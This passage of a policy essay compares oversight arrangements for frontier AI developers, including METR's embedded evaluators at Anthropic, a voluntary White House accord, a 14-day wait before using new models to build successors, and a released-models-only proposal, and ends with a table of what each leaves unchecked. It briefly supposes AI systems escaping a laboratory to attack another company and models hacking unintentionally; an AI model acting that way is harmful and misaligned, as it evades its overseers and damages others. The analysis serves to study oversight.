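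The arrangement is still much better than a confidential summary. An embedded evaluator could check the figures in a safety case against the company's own logs, which no official in California can do. The main doubt is how much the public will see, given how much Anthropic cut from METR's November report.

The White House accord of September 29 extends a more limited version of this to six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company agrees to have controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

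The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company decides what the controls are intended to do, an auditor could approve weak controls that work as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that have little in common.

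In its favour, the accord covers training as well as release, and lists unintended hacking by models among the things to control. It also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in about February 2027.

As it stands, the accord looks more like Responsible Care than INPO. Like the nuclear companies, the six companies want to avoid a disaster that would turn the public against all of them. But no insurer raises their premiums after a bad audit, and a company that ignores its auditor doesn't risk action by a regulator like the NRC. They also compete much harder than the nuclear companies did. Most US power companies in the 1980s had a local monopoly and lost nothing by teaching another company how to run a reactor. An AI company that explains its safety methods may have to reveal how it trains its models.

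### Two proposals from November 2026

None of these arrangements directly limits what a company may do with a model before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that tests before release come too late, because using a model in-house can be dangerous and even a model that is only stored could be stolen.

Some people would rather not regulate AI development. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI companies to drug companies, which experiment freely but must prove that a drug is safe before it reaches pharmacies. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI system could escape the laboratory and attack another company, and a drug can't. Governments also regulate some laboratories long before there is anything to sell. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reviewed the rules on dangerous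 pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, and found limits on who inside an organisation may have access to them. They recommended similar limits for AI.

Delaying only the public release could make things worse. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes such delays unless the company also delays development and in-house use. Otherwise the company keeps working with its best model while everyone else knows less about it.

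On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a US law, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Even without such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to develop later ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The law Amodei wants would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

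The wait would give staff time to find out how a model behaves before it helps build a successor that might inherit its faults. But Anthropic finished its three unreleased models roughly two months apart, so even after a fourteen-day wait, each could have worked on the next for about three-quarters of the gap.

The main objection is that nobody outside the company can tell whether it is waiting. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, notes that the rule exempts work on safety and security, and that Anthropic decides which work counts. This is a serious problem because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. METR's embedded staff could in principle compare the dates with the company's records, so the objection is a reason to combine the two arrangements.

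The blog also mentions a check that Anthropic doesn't control. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company told investors about a delay of more than a month. Securities law protects shareholders rather than third parties, but it could at least make someone liable if that statement is false.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but thinks its plan is far too weak. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States can't slow down for that long without an agreement with China. If he is right, no waiting period that one country could adopt alone would be long enough.

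A week earlier, Jacob Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposed that AI companies should use only publicly released models for their own research. Using METR's data, he estimated that Anthropic's in-house models led its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index between February and September. His rule would close that gap for research. The public could then see the capabilities of the models used to build their successors, and companies could still earn money from their best work. He concedes that the rule would not slow AI enough by itself.

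The problem with the rule is that a model can be safe for research but not for the public, or the reverse. A model that could help a stranger make a biological weapon may be harmless when an engineer uses it to tidy up code. A model that behaves well in a public chatbot may be dangerous once staff remove its filters and give it access to the company's computers. The rule could also push a company to release a model early because its researchers are waiting to use it.

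Brinton could answer that companies would work harder on their filters if their own research depended on those filters. That seems likely. The rule would also be a little easier to check than a 14-day wait, because anyone can see which models are on sale. Someone would still have to look inside the company to see which models its researchers use.

### Which premise each arrangement checks

An arrangement that checks only an operator's competence or only its accountability leaves the other to trust. None of these arrangements can check the remaining premise, that regulation exists only to make up for poor operators.

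| Arrangement | Is the operator competent? | Is the operator accountable? | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Yes, through exams and headquarters representatives | Upward, to two departments | Near misses, which outsiders can't see |
| INPO | Yes, through inspections by peers | To peers, an insurer and the NRC | Ratings, which the public can't see |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members judged themselves | Hardly at all | Almost everything |
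| Management-based regulation | Partly, through the plan and records | Yes, if an inspector can impose penalties | Whether a well-kept plan is a good one |
| Safety case | Yes, claim by claim | Only if an outsider can reject it | Hazards that nobody thought to include |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, with access to internal systems | Partly, through publication | Whatever Anthropic withholds or cuts |
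| White House accord's auditor | Partly, by testing the company's controls | To a committee of the company's board | Whether the controls are strict enough |
| 14-day wait | No | Only if an outsider can check the records | Which work counts as safety research |
| Released models only | Partly, since the public can test the model | Partly, since the public knows it exists | How the model behaves with in-house access |
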